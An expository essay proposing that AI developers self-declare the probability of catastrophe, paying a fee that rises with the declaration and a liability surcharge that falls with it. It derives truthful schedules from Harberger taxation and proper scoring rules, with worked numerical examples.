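# Self-declared AI risk with risk-based fees and liability tied to the declaration

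## From self-assessed property tax to self-assessed risk

Self-declared AI risk is a form of regulation in which the developer of an AI system tells a regulator how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe. The developer pays a fee in advance, which rises with the stated probability. If the catastrophe happens, the developer also owes a surcharge on top of compensation to the victims. The surcharge is larger the lower the stated probability was, and it can be enormous for a developer that stated a low risk. If the two charges are set correctly, a developer expects to pay least when it states the probability it believes.

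The declaration, d, is the probability of harm the developer states, and p is the probability it privately believes. Suppose p is 1%, the fee is $10 billion times d, and the surcharge is $10 billion times minus the natural logarithm of d. (The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so the minus sign makes the surcharge positive, and it rises without limit as d approaches zero.) Declaring 1% costs $100 million in advance and $46.1 billion if the harm occurs. Declaring 0.1% cuts the fee to $10 million but raises the surcharge to $69.1 billion. Since the developer believes it has a 1% chance of owing the surcharge, the lower declaration saves $90 million in fees but adds about $230 million in expected surcharge. Understating the risk therefore loses money on average, at least for a developer that cares only about its average cost and could pay $69 billion.

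The logic comes from a proposal for taxing land that is more than sixty years old, and it is easier to follow there first.

### What the regulator cannot see

The textbook remedy for an activity that endangers outsiders is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which equals the expected harm to others (the size of the harm times its probability). The developer of a system with a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage would owe $100 million. Setting this tax requires knowing the probability. A legislature can avoid that problem by relying on strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm compensates the victims whether or not it was careless. Nobody needs to know the probability beforehand, because the developer pays after the harm occurs. But the regulator then has no estimate from the developer to use when deciding whether to inspect a system, delay it or forbid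 it.

Courts sometimes add punitive damages to compensation to punish a wrongdoer or deter others. A jury sets them by judging how badly the defendant behaved. The surcharge also comes on top of what the victims receive, but it follows from a number the developer chose in advance.

The developer has what economists call private information, meaning that it knows something the other side cannot observe. It has run the tests, watched the training runs and heard its engineers argue. A regulator can order more tests and hire equally skilled people to run them, but no outsider can directly check what the company believes. *Taking Compensation Private* (Bell and Parchomovsky, 2006) describes the same obstacle in the law of compulsory purchase. Courts award owners the market value of a home but not its extra worth to the family living in it, because no third party can observe or verify that extra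 worth.

Under current rules, developers already report some of what they know about their risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supply such a framework to the EU AI Office. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans that developers write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Californian and European duties and mentions risk management criteria and fines, but no duty to state a probability of catastrophe. In California, a developer that breaches its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a hundredth of the fee in the example above. Because the fine is for breaking commitments and doesn't depend on the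 size of the risk, if anything it gives a developer a reason to commit to little.

When companies choose how to describe their risk, they mostly avoid figures. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is prepared to accept. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The companies may still have private estimates of the kind a declaration would require, since a tolerance is a limit rather than an estimate, but an outsider can infer little from the documents. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company that never states its tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it picks, and that third parties then have trouble scrutinising it.

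A regulator that only asked developers for a probability would probably get a low one, because a high figure invites inspections and press coverage and worries investors. A fee that rises with the figure strengthens the incentive to understate it. The developer in the example saves $90 million by declaring 0.1% instead of 1%, and the whole $100 million by declaring zero. A surcharge on its own creates the opposite incentive. It falls to zero at a declaration of 100%, so every developer would declare 100% to avoid it. Whether people overstate or understate depends on how their answer will be used. Bell and Parchomovsky start from owners who are claiming compensation and so have an incentive to exaggerate their property's value, whereas owners filing a tax return have an incentive to understate it.

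### Harberger's tax and the balance inside it

At a conference in Santiago in December 1962, the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a way for Latin American governments to assess land for taxation reasonably close to its true value, without leaving room for bribery. Each owner would declare the property's value, the declarations would be published, and the owner would have to sell to any bidder who offered, say, 20% more than the declared value. Harberger (1965), in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, called this "simple and essentially foolproof". Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, revived the idea without the 20% margin. In their version, which they call the Harberger tax, the owner states a price, pays a yearly tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Stating a high price raises the owner's tax, while stating a low one risks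 a forced sale for less than the property is worth to the owner. Posner, in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, gives lay readers the example of an owner who values her house at one cent and loses it to a buyer.

Whether the two pressures meet at the true value depends on the tax rate, and a short calculation shows how. Let v be what the house is worth to its owner, x the price she states, t the yearly tax rate, and q(x) the chance that a buyer takes the house during the year, which falls as the price rises. She pays t·x whatever happens. If a buyer comes, she gives up something worth v and receives x. Her expected gain from stating x is therefore

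q(x)·(x − v) − t·x.

Now let her raise the price by one dollar, starting from v. She collects the extra dollar only if a sale goes through, so it is worth q(v) to her. It costs her t in tax. The higher price also drives off a few buyers, but that loses her nothing at this point, because at a price of v she is indifferent between the house and the money. (In calculus, the slope of her expected gain is q(x) + q′(x)·(x − v) − t, and the middle term vanishes where x = v.) The true value can be her best answer only if

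t = q(v).

An owner declares her true value only if the tax rate equals the probability of a sale at that value. She overstates the value if the rate is lower and understates it if the rate is higher. Posner and Weyl reach the same condition with a tax and a turnover rate that are both 30%. Each additional dollar of declared price then brings the owner 30 cents in expected sale proceeds and costs her 30 cents in tax.

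Numbers for an actual house make the condition less abstract. Say that the house is worth $400,000 to its owner, that the chance of a sale within the year at that price is 10%, and that each further $20,000 on the price takes one percentage point off the chance. Under a 10% tax, stating $400,000 costs her $40,000 and leaves her indifferent to a sale. If she states $440,000, the tax rises to $44,000, and an 8% chance of a $40,000 profit gives back only $3,200, for a net cost of $40,800. If she states $360,000, the tax falls to $36,000, but she now has a 12% chance of losing $40,000 on a forced sale, and the net cost is again $40,800. Honesty wins by $800 either way. Other tax rates lead the same owner to other prices:

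| Yearly tax rate | Owner's best price | Chance of a sale at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | 5% |
| 2.5% | $475,000 | 6.25% |
| 5% | $450,000 | 7.5% |
| 10% | $400,000 | 10% |
| 15% | $350,000 | 12.5% |

The right tax rate depends on v, which the tax authority does not know. If the owner of the same house valued it at $500,000, the chance of a sale at her true value would be 5%, so the 10% tax would be too high for her and her best price would be $450,000. An owner who valued the house at $300,000 would overstate its value and declare $350,000. A single rate pulls every declaration halfway toward the one value it fits. Posner and Weyl concede in a footnote that when the owner's value is uncertain, no tax rate can match the efficient rate of turnover exactly.

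The terms of the forced sale matter just as much. Under Harberger's original margin, a buyer has to pay $480,000 for a house declared at $400,000, so the owner risks much less by declaring a low value. In the house example, the margin lowers the tax rate at which the owner declares truthfully from 10% to 2.4%. If the rate stayed at 10%, she would declare about $347,000. Harberger's scheme is self-enforcing, as he described it, in the sense that no official has to value anything, but somebody still has to choose a tax rate that suits the margin and the market, and a wrong choice skews every declaration.

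Partners who break up a firm face a similar balance, in an example Posner and Weyl take from earlier work by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer. Each partner submits a bid for the whole company, and the higher bidder buys the other out at the average of the two bids. Suppose partner A owns 60% and expects to win with 60% probability. An extra dollar on her bid raises the average by 50 cents. If she wins, she pays that increase on the 40% she buys, an expected cost of 12 cents. If she loses, she receives it on the 60% she sells, an expected gain of 12 cents. She gains nothing by bidding below what the company is worth to her, because she doesn't know whether she will buy or sell, and the expected cost and gain are equal.

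### Why its modern advocates set the tax too low for honesty

Harberger wanted self-assessment to raise revenue. The legal scholar Saul Levmore, whose 1982 article *Self-Assessed Valuation Systems for Tort and Other Law* brought the device into American legal scholarship, also saw it mainly as a way to raise revenue. As Bell and Parchomovsky summarise his argument, Levmore began with the income tax, where people report their own earnings and penalties discourage them from reporting too little. He proposed that owners assess their own property the same way. The penalty for reporting too little would be a forced sale, which the government or other buyers could demand. The idea's other originators, according to Posner and Weyl, were the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, the French economist Maurice Allais, and Nicolaus Tideman, who developed Harberger's scheme in 1969.

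Posner and Weyl wanted to use the tax to stop owners from holding out. An owner who can refuse any offer has a small monopoly and tends to demand more than the property is worth to her, which prevents some sales that would benefit both sides. A Harberger tax at the turnover rate ends the holding out, but it also taxes improvements. In their example, an owner can spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value by $100,000. A 30% tax takes $30,000 of the increase, so she would lose $5,000 on a worthwhile project. At 10% she keeps $90,000 and goes ahead. Because the harm from each distortion grows roughly with its square, they calculate that the 10% tax still secures about five-ninths of the 30% tax's gain from freer sales, with only about one-ninth of its damage to investment. They recommend a rate well below turnover. They give a range of 5 to 10% a year for most assets in their abstract, and in the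 article they cite a calculation by Weyl and Anthony Zhang that puts the near-optimal rate at 2.5%.

Posner and Weyl accept that owners will overstate. At 2.5%, the owner in the house example declares $475,000, which is $75,000 too high, and they would accept that error to keep her willing to repair the roof. The error matters more to anyone who uses self-assessment to learn the true figure, as an AI regulator would.

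Epstein (2014), the sharpest sceptic, wrote before the revival. *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* argued that a self-assessment scheme must at least penalise both undervaluation and overvaluation, since a penalty for undervaluing does no good if owners can overvalue with impunity. The scheme must also constrain the party that forces the sale, whether a private bidder or the state, and this is harder to achieve because constraining both sides of a market is far more difficult than constraining one. Epstein admired Levmore's article, which he called "eerily insightful", but observed that thirty years of scholarly enthusiasm had produced no move to adopt such a scheme in any active real estate market, even as an experiment. He did not think satisfaction with the existing system explained this, because complaints about assessments and compensation were as loud as ever.

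Posner and Weyl attribute the lack of adoption to the lack of modern information technology. Without it, they argue, the tax would have been hard to run, would have needed low rates and would have brought small gains, but cheap sensors, online registries and automatic pricing now make it more worthwhile. This can only partly explain the lack of adoption, because Taiwan ran a similar regime from 1954 to 1977 without any of those technologies. Chang's *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* found that most landowners there rationally under-reported. Posner and Weyl also note that the threat of purchase may not keep declarations honest where an asset has only one plausible buyer, because buyer and owner can agree to keep the declared price low and share the tax they save. They think such deals are fragile, since the buyer can always break the agreement and buy at the low price, and that a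 Harberger tax weakened by such deals would still allocate property better than full ownership does. They also grant that their discussion is exploratory and that only evidence can settle whether the system would work.

Other objections concern the forced sale itself. *Radical Markets*, a Cato Institute review of the book in which Posner and Weyl later expanded the proposal, calls the forced sale "horrific" because a family that had named an honest price would still have to sell its home to the first stranger who offered more. The reviewer adds that most assets have close substitutes, so the monopoly that Posner and Weyl want to cure is weak. Harberger had already heard the complaint about forced sales from lawyers, and replied that an owner who states the price at which she would be willing to sell should not mind selling for 20% more. His reply holds if "value" means the price at which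 she is indifferent between selling and keeping, but many people have never worked out that price for their home and would resent having to. *In Defense of the Fee Simple* (2025) defends ordinary ownership against Posner and Weyl and against the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell, who sees the landowner's perpetual veto over a sale as a barrier to putting urban land to better use.

A transition would also impose losses on current owners. Posner and Weyl estimate that a tax of 5 to 10% a year would reduce the value of privately held capital by 50 to 75%, because buyers would subtract future tax bills from their offers. They respond that the public can compensate the losers, and that a government could start with newly created rights that nobody owns yet.

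### From a price to a probability

In the AI version, the declared probability replaces the stated price, the declaration fee replaces the yearly tax, and the surcharge replaces the forced sale. A developer that declares too low a probability risks a surcharge larger than the fee it saved, just as an owner who states too low a price risks having to sell her house for less than it is worth to her. The scheme passes Epstein's first test because the fee discourages high declarations and the surcharge discourages low ones.

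Several objections to the land tax are weaker when applied to self-assessed risk. The developer keeps its system and owes only money, so nobody has to give up something they are attached to. The fee can apply to systems that do not exist yet, which is close to the gradual start that Posner and Weyl recommend. Epstein's second demand is also easier to meet, because liability depends on a catastrophe rather than on a buyer who could bid strategically or agree privately with the developer to keep the declaration low. People still have to decide whether the harm took place and whether the system caused it, and they may have interests of their own.

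The main thing lost in moving from property to risk is the buyer. Any buyer can test a stated price at any time, and has a motive to look for underpriced houses because the first to find one can profit. A declared risk is tested only when harm occurs. Nobody earns anything by discovering that a developer has declared 0.1% while believing 1%, and such a developer can expect to get away with it for a long time. If the 1% applies to each year separately, the developer has a 90% chance of going ten years without the harm, and an even chance of going sixty-nine. In the example above, lowering the price of a house from $400,000 to $350,000 raises the chance of a sale from 10% to 12.5%, but declaring a lower risk doesn't make a test come any sooner. All the deterrence therefore has to come from the size of the surcharge, and a penalty that falls due one time in a hundred must be a hundred times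 as large as the expected cost it is meant to impose. This is where the figures of $46 billion and $69 billion come from.

The occurrence of harm also doesn't prove that a developer lied. An event with a true probability of 0.1% will occasionally happen to developers that declared 0.1% in good faith, and they owe the same $69 billion as a developer that declared it in bad faith, because the surcharge is based on the declared number regardless of motive.

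A prediction market, where people trade on future events, could bring the buyer back. *Unihedge* (Corn and Rožman, 2021) describes one built around a Harberger tax. Traders own "lots", each of which wins if an asset's price lands in a given range in a given period. The owner of a lot states a price for it, pays tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who meets it. The taxes go into a pool, which goes to whoever holds the winning lot. Others can therefore challenge the price of a stake in an uncertain event before the event takes place. But these lots settle against an exchange rate that anyone can look up, over periods such as a day or a week. A lot on an AI catastrophe might stay open for decades, and its owner would want some assurance that the pool would still exist.

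Self-assessed risk also differs from self-assessed property value because the person declaring it can easily be wrong. An owner can hardly be mistaken about what her house is worth to her, since that is a fact about her, whereas the risk from an AI system is a fact about the world. Even a scheme that works perfectly reveals only what the developer believes, which may be far from the real risk.

Risk is in one respect easier to price than property, because the chance of harm does not depend on what the developer declares. With property, the chance that a buyer appears depends on the stated price and on how the owner's valuation compares with everyone else's, so no single tax rate suits every owner. The regulator can also choose how the surcharge varies with the declared risk, whereas Harberger's tax collector had only one rate to set. The logarithmic surcharge uses both facts, so that under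 the same schedule, developers with quite different beliefs each minimize their expected cost by declaring what they believe. A developer that believes the risk is 5% has an expected cost of about $2.0 billion if it declares 5%, compared with $2.4 billion if it declares 1% and $2.15 billion if it declares 10%.

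## Which fee and liability schedules reward a truthful probability

A developer that believes the risk is p and declares d expects to pay

f(d) + p·L(d),

where f(d) is the declaration fee and L(d) is the surcharge. The developer pays the fee for certain, and expects to owe the surcharge with probability p. Compensation to the victims is missing from the formula because it is the same whatever the developer declared. The regulator wants d = p to be the cheapest declaration, and it needs this to hold for every p at once, since it doesn't know the p of the developer in front of it. A pair of curves that manages this is a truthful schedule.

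### The condition for truth

Suppose the developer raises its declaration slightly. The fee changes at the rate f′(d), which is positive, and the surcharge at the rate L′(d), which is negative. At the cheapest declaration the two effects on expected cost cancel, so f′(d) + p·L′(d) = 0. An honest developer sits at d = p, so the cancelling has to happen there for every p. Writing d in place of p gives the condition

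f′(d) = −d·L′(d).

To reward a truthful declaration, the schedules must make the last dollar of fee reduce the expected surcharge by exactly one dollar, calculated at the declared probability. In the running example, raising the declaration by 0.01 percentage points adds $1 million to the fee. Suppose a developer believes its risk is 1%. If it declares 1%, that increase cuts its surcharge by about $100 million. A 1% chance of saving $100 million is worth $1 million, which equals the added fee, so the developer has no reason to change its declaration. If it declares 0.1%, the same increase cuts the surcharge by about $950 million, which is worth $9.5 million to the developer, so it gains by declaring a higher probability. If it declares 5%, the increase cuts the surcharge by only $20 million, which is worth $0.2 million, so it gains by declaring a lower probability.

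If the surcharge L(d) falls over the whole range of d, the condition also makes declaring p cheaper in expectation than any other declaration, however far from p. The slope of the developer's expected cost is then −L′(d)·(d − p). Since −L′(d) is positive, expected cost falls until d = p and rises after it.

A regulator can therefore choose either the fee curve or the surcharge curve freely, but that choice determines the other up to a constant. It can add a flat registration charge to the fee, or a flat sum to the surcharge, without changing what anyone declares. It cannot make the surcharge steeper just to be stricter without adjusting the fee to match.

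### The same problem in forecasting

Statisticians met this problem when they asked how to pay a weather forecaster. A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's pay from the probability she stated and what then happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if her expected reward is higher when she states her real belief than when she states any other probability. A developer who declares risk d pays a fee f(d), plus liability L(d) if harm occurs, so its reward is −f(d) without harm and −f(d) − L(d) with it. A truthful schedule is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule in which the developer always pays the regulator.

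The general solution for yes-or-no events carries the name of the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery give it a rigorous form. Translated into costs, it starts from C(p), the least that a developer with belief p can expect to pay. If C is any curve that bends downward, the pair

L(d) = C′(d) and f(d) = C(d) − d·C′(d)

is truthful, and every truthful pair arises in this way. In the running example C(p) is $10 billion times p·(1 − ln p), which comes to $560.5 million at a belief of 1%.

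Because of the downward bend, the expected charge per point of risk must fall as the risk rises, unless the regulator pays developers to declare zero. A developer that believes its risk is 0.1% expects to pay $79 million, which is 7.9 times the product of that risk and $10 billion. At 10%, the multiple is 3.3. A legislature might dislike this, because without a payment for declaring zero, no truthful schedule can charge the riskiest developers a higher rate, as a progressive income tax does with the highest earners.

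A second representation, which Gneiting and Raftery take from work by Schervish in 1989, is easier to picture. The regulator threatens every developer with the largest surcharge on the schedule, then sells relief from it in small pieces. Some pieces cancel a dollar of surcharge for a tenth of a cent today, others for one cent, and others for fifty. A developer that believes the risk is 1% should buy every piece that costs less than a cent per dollar and leave the rest. Declaring a risk of d means buying every piece with a price up to d, and the fee is the total bill. The developer has no reason to misstate its belief, because each purchase is a separate bet and the declaration only determines which bets it takes. Apart from flat charges, truthful schedules differ only in how much relief they offer at each price.

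Both representations rely on assumptions from the forecasting literature. The results of Savage and of Gneiting and Raftery assume risk neutrality, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out, and a rule that is proper for someone who cares only about average payments may not be proper for anyone else. The event must also have a chance to occur. Savage gave the example of a geologist who advises an oil company. If the company drills only when he is optimistic, his pessimistic forecasts are never tested, and the company cannot literally offer him the contract. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the practical part of Savage's paper, quotes the passage, which also gives the examples of operations that are not attempted and students who are not admitted. A regulator that forbids every system with a declaration above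 5% has the same problem. No surcharge can fall due on those declarations, so the schedule gives no reason for honesty above 5%.

### Three surcharges for the same fee

Most designers would probably start with a fee proportional to the declared probability, t·H·d, where t is a rate, H is the size of the harm and d is the declaration. At t = 1 the fee equals the declared expected harm, which is what a Pigouvian tax would charge if the regulator accepted the developer's declaration. The surcharge is harder to choose. Under each of the three formulas below, it falls as the declaration rises, which counters the fee's incentive to declare a low probability. However, the same developers would declare very different probabilities under the three formulas. The table uses t = 1 and sets the surcharge in the first formula at 50 times the harm for a declaration of zero.

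| Developer's belief | Declaration under 50·H·(1 − d) | Declaration under H/d | Declaration under −H·ln d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 22.4% | 5% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

A straight-line surcharge, m·H·(1 − d), is the simplest and fails worst. The developer's expected cost is

t·H·d + p·m·H·(1 − d) = H·[p·m + d·(t − p·m)],

which is itself a straight line in d. If p is below t/m, the line slopes up and the developer declares zero. If p is above t/m, the line slopes down and it declares 100%. With m = 50 the switch comes at 2%, so a developer that believes 1.9% denies any risk and one that believes 2.1% declares catastrophe certain. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, has a close relative as an exercise: the student shows that a penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome makes the best forecast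 0 below a probability of one half and 1 above it.

A laboratory test co-authored by Bessler (1989) examined strategic behaviour under an improper rule. It included only subjects who valued money linearly over the range of the rewards. Over many periods they behaved as the theory predicts, though inexperienced subjects sometimes missed the dominant strategy at first. An AI company would seldom make declarations, so it would get little practice, but it can hire someone to do the algebra above.

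The straight-line surcharge would still suit a regulator that wanted only to separate developers above 2% from those below. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study this kind of sorting in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. In their model, an AI provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu, and the licence's value depends on later evidence about the provider's system. (A footnote describes a version with penalties.) They prove that a menu can keep all non-compliant providers out and all compliant ones in only if the non-compliant cases form a closed, convex set, so that a random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. A cut-off on one probability meets this condition, since mixing a 3% system with a 5% one gives a probability between the two. But after sorting, the regulator would still not know whether a developer that declared zero believes the probability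 is 1.9% or one in a million.

The second surcharge, c·H/d, is inversely proportional to the declaration, so halving the stated risk doubles the liability. Here expected cost is H·(t·d + c·p/d), with a slope of H·(t − c·p/d²), and the cheapest declaration is

d = √(c·p/t).

With c = t, this is the square root of the belief, so a developer that believes 1% declares 10%. With $10 billion of harm, it pays a fee of $1 billion and faces a surcharge of $100 billion, for an expected total of $2 billion. If it had declared its real belief, the surcharge would have been $1 trillion and the expected total $10.1 billion, so honesty would cost it an extra $8.1 billion on average. Changing c only changes which belief is declared truthfully. At c = t/100, a developer that believes 1% tells the truth, but one that believes 4% declares 2%, and one that believes 0.01% declares 0.1%. Every declaration is the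 geometric mean of the developer's real belief and the one belief that would be declared truthfully at that c, much as a single Harberger tax rate pulled every house price halfway toward one value.

This distortion is reversible because each belief produces a different declaration. A regulator that knows the formula can square a declaration of 10% to recover the belief of 1%. It can also rewrite the schedule so that developers declare what they believe. If it charges t·H·√d in advance and t·H/√d after harm, a developer that believes 1% declares 1% and owes the same $1 billion and $100 billion as before. This is an example of the revelation principle, which says that whatever a scheme achieves when people respond strategically, another scheme can achieve by having them state their private information directly. Singh and colleagues also rely on this principle. The straight-line surcharge can't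 be fixed this way, because developers declare zero for hundreds of different beliefs.

With a proportional fee, only one surcharge satisfies the truth condition, up to a constant. The fee rises at the constant rate t·H, so the surcharge must satisfy L′(d) = −t·H/d. Integrating gives L(d) = −t·H·ln d plus a constant, and setting the constant to zero makes the surcharge zero at a declaration of 100%.

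The surcharge must also be scaled by the same number t as the fee. If it is −s·H·ln d instead, with s different from t, the cheapest declaration is (s/t)·p. If a legislature doubled the surcharge and left the fee alone, a developer who believes its risk is 1% would declare 2%. If it doubled only the fee, the same developer would declare 0.5%. Either change would shift declarations across the whole industry even though developers' beliefs stayed the same.

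This pair differs slightly from the logarithmic score in the forecasting literature, which charges −ln d if the event happens and −ln(1 − d) if it does not. On the same $10 billion scale, a declaration of 1% under the logarithmic score gives a fee of $100.5 million and a surcharge of $45.95 billion, almost the same as in the running example. The proportional fee avoids an absurd result of the logarithmic score at declarations above 50%, where the surcharge turns negative and a developer would get part of its fee back because the catastrophe had happened.

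### The running example, declaration by declaration

With t·H equal to $10 billion, a developer that believes the risk is 1% has these choices:

| Declaration | Fee | Surcharge if harm occurs | Expected total cost | Cost above the honest declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | $92.10 billion | $922.0 million | $361.5 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $69.08 billion | $700.8 million | $140.3 million |
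| 0.5% | $50 million | $52.98 billion | $579.8 million | $19.3 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $46.05 billion | $560.5 million | 0 |
| 2% | $200 million | $39.12 billion | $591.2 million | $30.7 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $23.03 billion | $1,230.3 million | $669.7 million |

If liability relief is treated as something a developer buys, a developer that declares 0.1% turns down $23.03 billion of cover priced at $90 million. By its own estimate, that cover is worth $230.3 million. The difference is the $140.3 million in the table.

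Overstating the risk also costs money. When the real belief is 1%, declaring ten times that costs $669.7 million, nearly five times as much as declaring a tenth of it. But understating costs more when the two errors are equal in percentage points. Declaring 1.9%, which is as far from 1% as 0.1% is, costs only $25.8 million.

A developer that declares 0.9% when its honest estimate is 1% loses only about half a million dollars on average. Every truthful schedule with smooth curves punishes small lies this weakly, because near the honest declaration the change in the fee and the change in expected liability almost cancel. The expected loss from a small lie therefore grows with the square of its size. Here it is roughly $10 billion × (d − p)²/(2p), where d is the declared probability and p is the honest estimate. The schedule strongly deters a developer from deliberately misstating its risk by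 a factor of ten but barely deters it from rounding in its own favour. This seems tolerable for catastrophic risk, since few regulators would act differently on 0.9% and 1%, though an industry that always rounds down could look slightly safer than it is.

Multiplying both charges by the same number changes the stakes but still rewards an honest declaration. If the scale were $10 million instead of $10 billion, a developer who believed the risk was 1% would lose only about $140,000 on average by declaring 0.1%, which is too little to make it consider its estimate carefully. In passages that Sono reprints, Savage recognizes that large swings in an expert's wealth give her a reason to think hard before she answers. But they also tempt her to report numbers that reflect her attitude to large gains and losses and not just her beliefs, and he hoped for small or even purely symbolic payments alongside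 an ordinary salary. That would hardly work for AI developers, because a company with billions of dollars at stake in a product launch would have little reason to care about symbolic payments.

### A quadratic pair and its weakness at low risk

The best-known alternative to the logarithm is the quadratic or Brier score, which the meteorological statistician Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. As a fee and a surcharge it becomes

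f(d) = K·d²/2 and L(d) = K·(1 − d).

The fee's slope is K·d and the surcharge's slope is −K, so the truth condition holds. The same straight-line surcharge produced all-or-nothing answers when paired with a proportional fee, but it produces truthful ones when the fee rises with the square of the declaration. Whether a surcharge rewards the truth therefore depends on the fee, and a regulator that copied another country's surcharge without its fee could get meaningless declarations.

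The quadratic pair has the advantage that the surcharge never exceeds K. If K is $100 billion, a developer that believes its risk is 1% and declares it pays a fee of $5 million and risks a surcharge of $99 billion, for an expected total of $995 million. If it declares zero, it pays no fee and risks a surcharge of $100 billion, for an expected total of $1 billion. Denying the risk raises its expected total by only $5 million, so it has little financial incentive to tell the truth, even though the surcharge it risks when honest is more than twice that in the logarithmic example.

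The smaller the risk, the less the quadratic pair penalizes understating it relative to the logarithmic pair. Declaring a tenth of the probability one believes costs an amount proportional to that believed probability under the logarithmic pair, and to its square under the quadratic pair.

| Developer's belief | Cost of declaring a tenth of it, logarithmic pair | Cost of declaring a tenth of it, quadratic pair |
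|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.4 million | $405 |
| 0.1% | $14.0 million | $40,500 |
| 1% | $140.3 million | $4.05 million |
| 10% | $1.40 billion | $405 million |

The regulator would have to raise K to about $3.5 trillion for a declaration of 0.1% to cost the 1% developer as much as it does under the logarithmic pair.

The same property affects forecasts of rare natural events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compared the quadratic and logarithmic rules for an event with a true probability of 0.001. Both gave the best expected score to a forecast of 0.001, as proper rules must. But the quadratic penalty depends on the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, so a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. The developer that believes its risk is 1% would therefore expect to pay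 less by declaring zero than by declaring 2.5%, although zero denies the risk entirely and 2.5% overstates it by a factor of two and a half. The logarithmic rule depends on relative differences and gives a forecast of zero an expected score of minus infinity. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the quadratic rule "will over-encourage prediction of very small or zero probabilities", and that the problem worsens as events become more extreme. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) favors the logarithmic rule for rare events for a similar reason.

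These papers mostly concern ranking existing forecasts, where a rule that scores the better forecast only slightly higher can still be enough if there are thousands of forecasts to average. A developer deciding what to declare does not have that many cases, and its whole incentive to be truthful is the size of that difference. The case against the quadratic pair is therefore stronger here than in meteorology. The earthquake study allows that the quadratic rule may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous, but that exception hardly applies to a regulator worried about catastrophes.

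The weakness comes from the prices at which relief is sold. The quadratic pair spreads its $100 billion of relief evenly over prices from zero to a dollar per dollar of relief. Only 1% of it, $1 billion, costs less than a cent per dollar, so the 1% developer gains little by buying it. The other $99 billion is worth buying only for developers that think a catastrophe is more likely than 1%, and most of it only for those that think it is more likely than 10%. The logarithmic pair offers as much relief at prices between 0.1 and 1 cent per dollar as between 1 and 10 cents, $23.03 billion in each case. A regulator could design other truthful pairs that concentrate the relief around the probabilities it expects developers to hold.

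### Why the logarithmic surcharge has no upper limit

The logarithmic surcharge grows without limit as the declaration approaches zero, and so must any surcharge that rewards truthful declarations when paired with a proportional fee. A developer that believes the probability is p would save $10 billion × p/2 in fees by declaring p/2. To deter this, the expected increase in the surcharge, which is p times the actual increase, must exceed the saving. The surcharge must therefore rise by more than $5 billion each time the declaration is halved, whether from 1% or from one in a million. (The logarithmic surcharge rises by $6.93 billion.) Because the declaration can be halved indefinitely, the surcharge has no upper limit.

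The quadratic pair avoids this problem because its fee nearly vanishes at low declarations. Halving a declaration of one in a million saves that developer less than four cents, so a very small increase in the surcharge is enough to outweigh the saving. No truthful schedule that extends down to zero can combine a bounded surcharge with a fee proportional to the declared probability.

In practice, the surcharge grows slowly as the declared probability falls. A declaration of one in a million carries a fee of $10,000 and a surcharge of $138 billion. At one in a billion, the fee is $10 and the surcharge is $207 billion. The surcharge is infinite only for a declaration of exactly zero. Gneiting and Raftery allow an infinite penalty when a forecaster has called an event impossible and it happens.

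Experimenters who pay real people cannot impose an infinite penalty. Decision Science News' *Score with scoring rules* (2009) reports that Robert Winkler, in an experiment published in 1971, treated every forecast below 0.001 as 0.001 when he imposed the penalty. A regulator could set a similar floor, but it would have to apply the floor to the fee as well. Suppose it capped the surcharge at $69.1 billion, the amount for a declaration of 0.1%, but let the fee keep falling to zero. A developer that believed the risk was 0.1% could then declare zero, save its $10 million fee and owe no more after a catastrophe. If 0.1% is instead the lowest declaration allowed, with a fee of $10 million to match, developers that believe the risk is higher still do best by telling the truth. Those that believe it is lower all declare 0.1%, so the regulator learns only that each believes the risk is 0.1% or less.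 The floor also has to be high enough for the developer to pay the corresponding surcharge, because the surcharge effectively stops rising once it exceeds the company's assets.

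## What a surcharge on excess harm reveals about the size of losses

A declared probability doesn't measure how bad the catastrophe would be. The running example fixed the harm at $10 billion, but a developer may think its system could do $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion, with a different chance of each. A regulator could instead have the developer declare a loss D, pay a fee on every dollar declared, and after a catastrophe pay a surcharge on any harm above D. A company that declared $10 billion and caused $30 billion would pay the surcharge on $20 billion. Proposals for banks to declare their own maximum trading losses, with a penalty for exceeding them, use the same idea. Under these charges, D does not measure the harm the developer expects.

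### The declared loss is a quantile

Let X be the harm over the period, which is zero if there is no catastrophe. With a fee of a per declared dollar and a surcharge of b per excess dollar, the developer expects to pay

a·D + b·E[max(X − D, 0)],

where E[…] is the average over everything the developer thinks might happen. Raising the declaration by a dollar costs a for certain. It saves b if the harm turns out to exceed D, and nothing otherwise. The developer therefore keeps raising D until the two balance, at

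P(X > D) = a/b.

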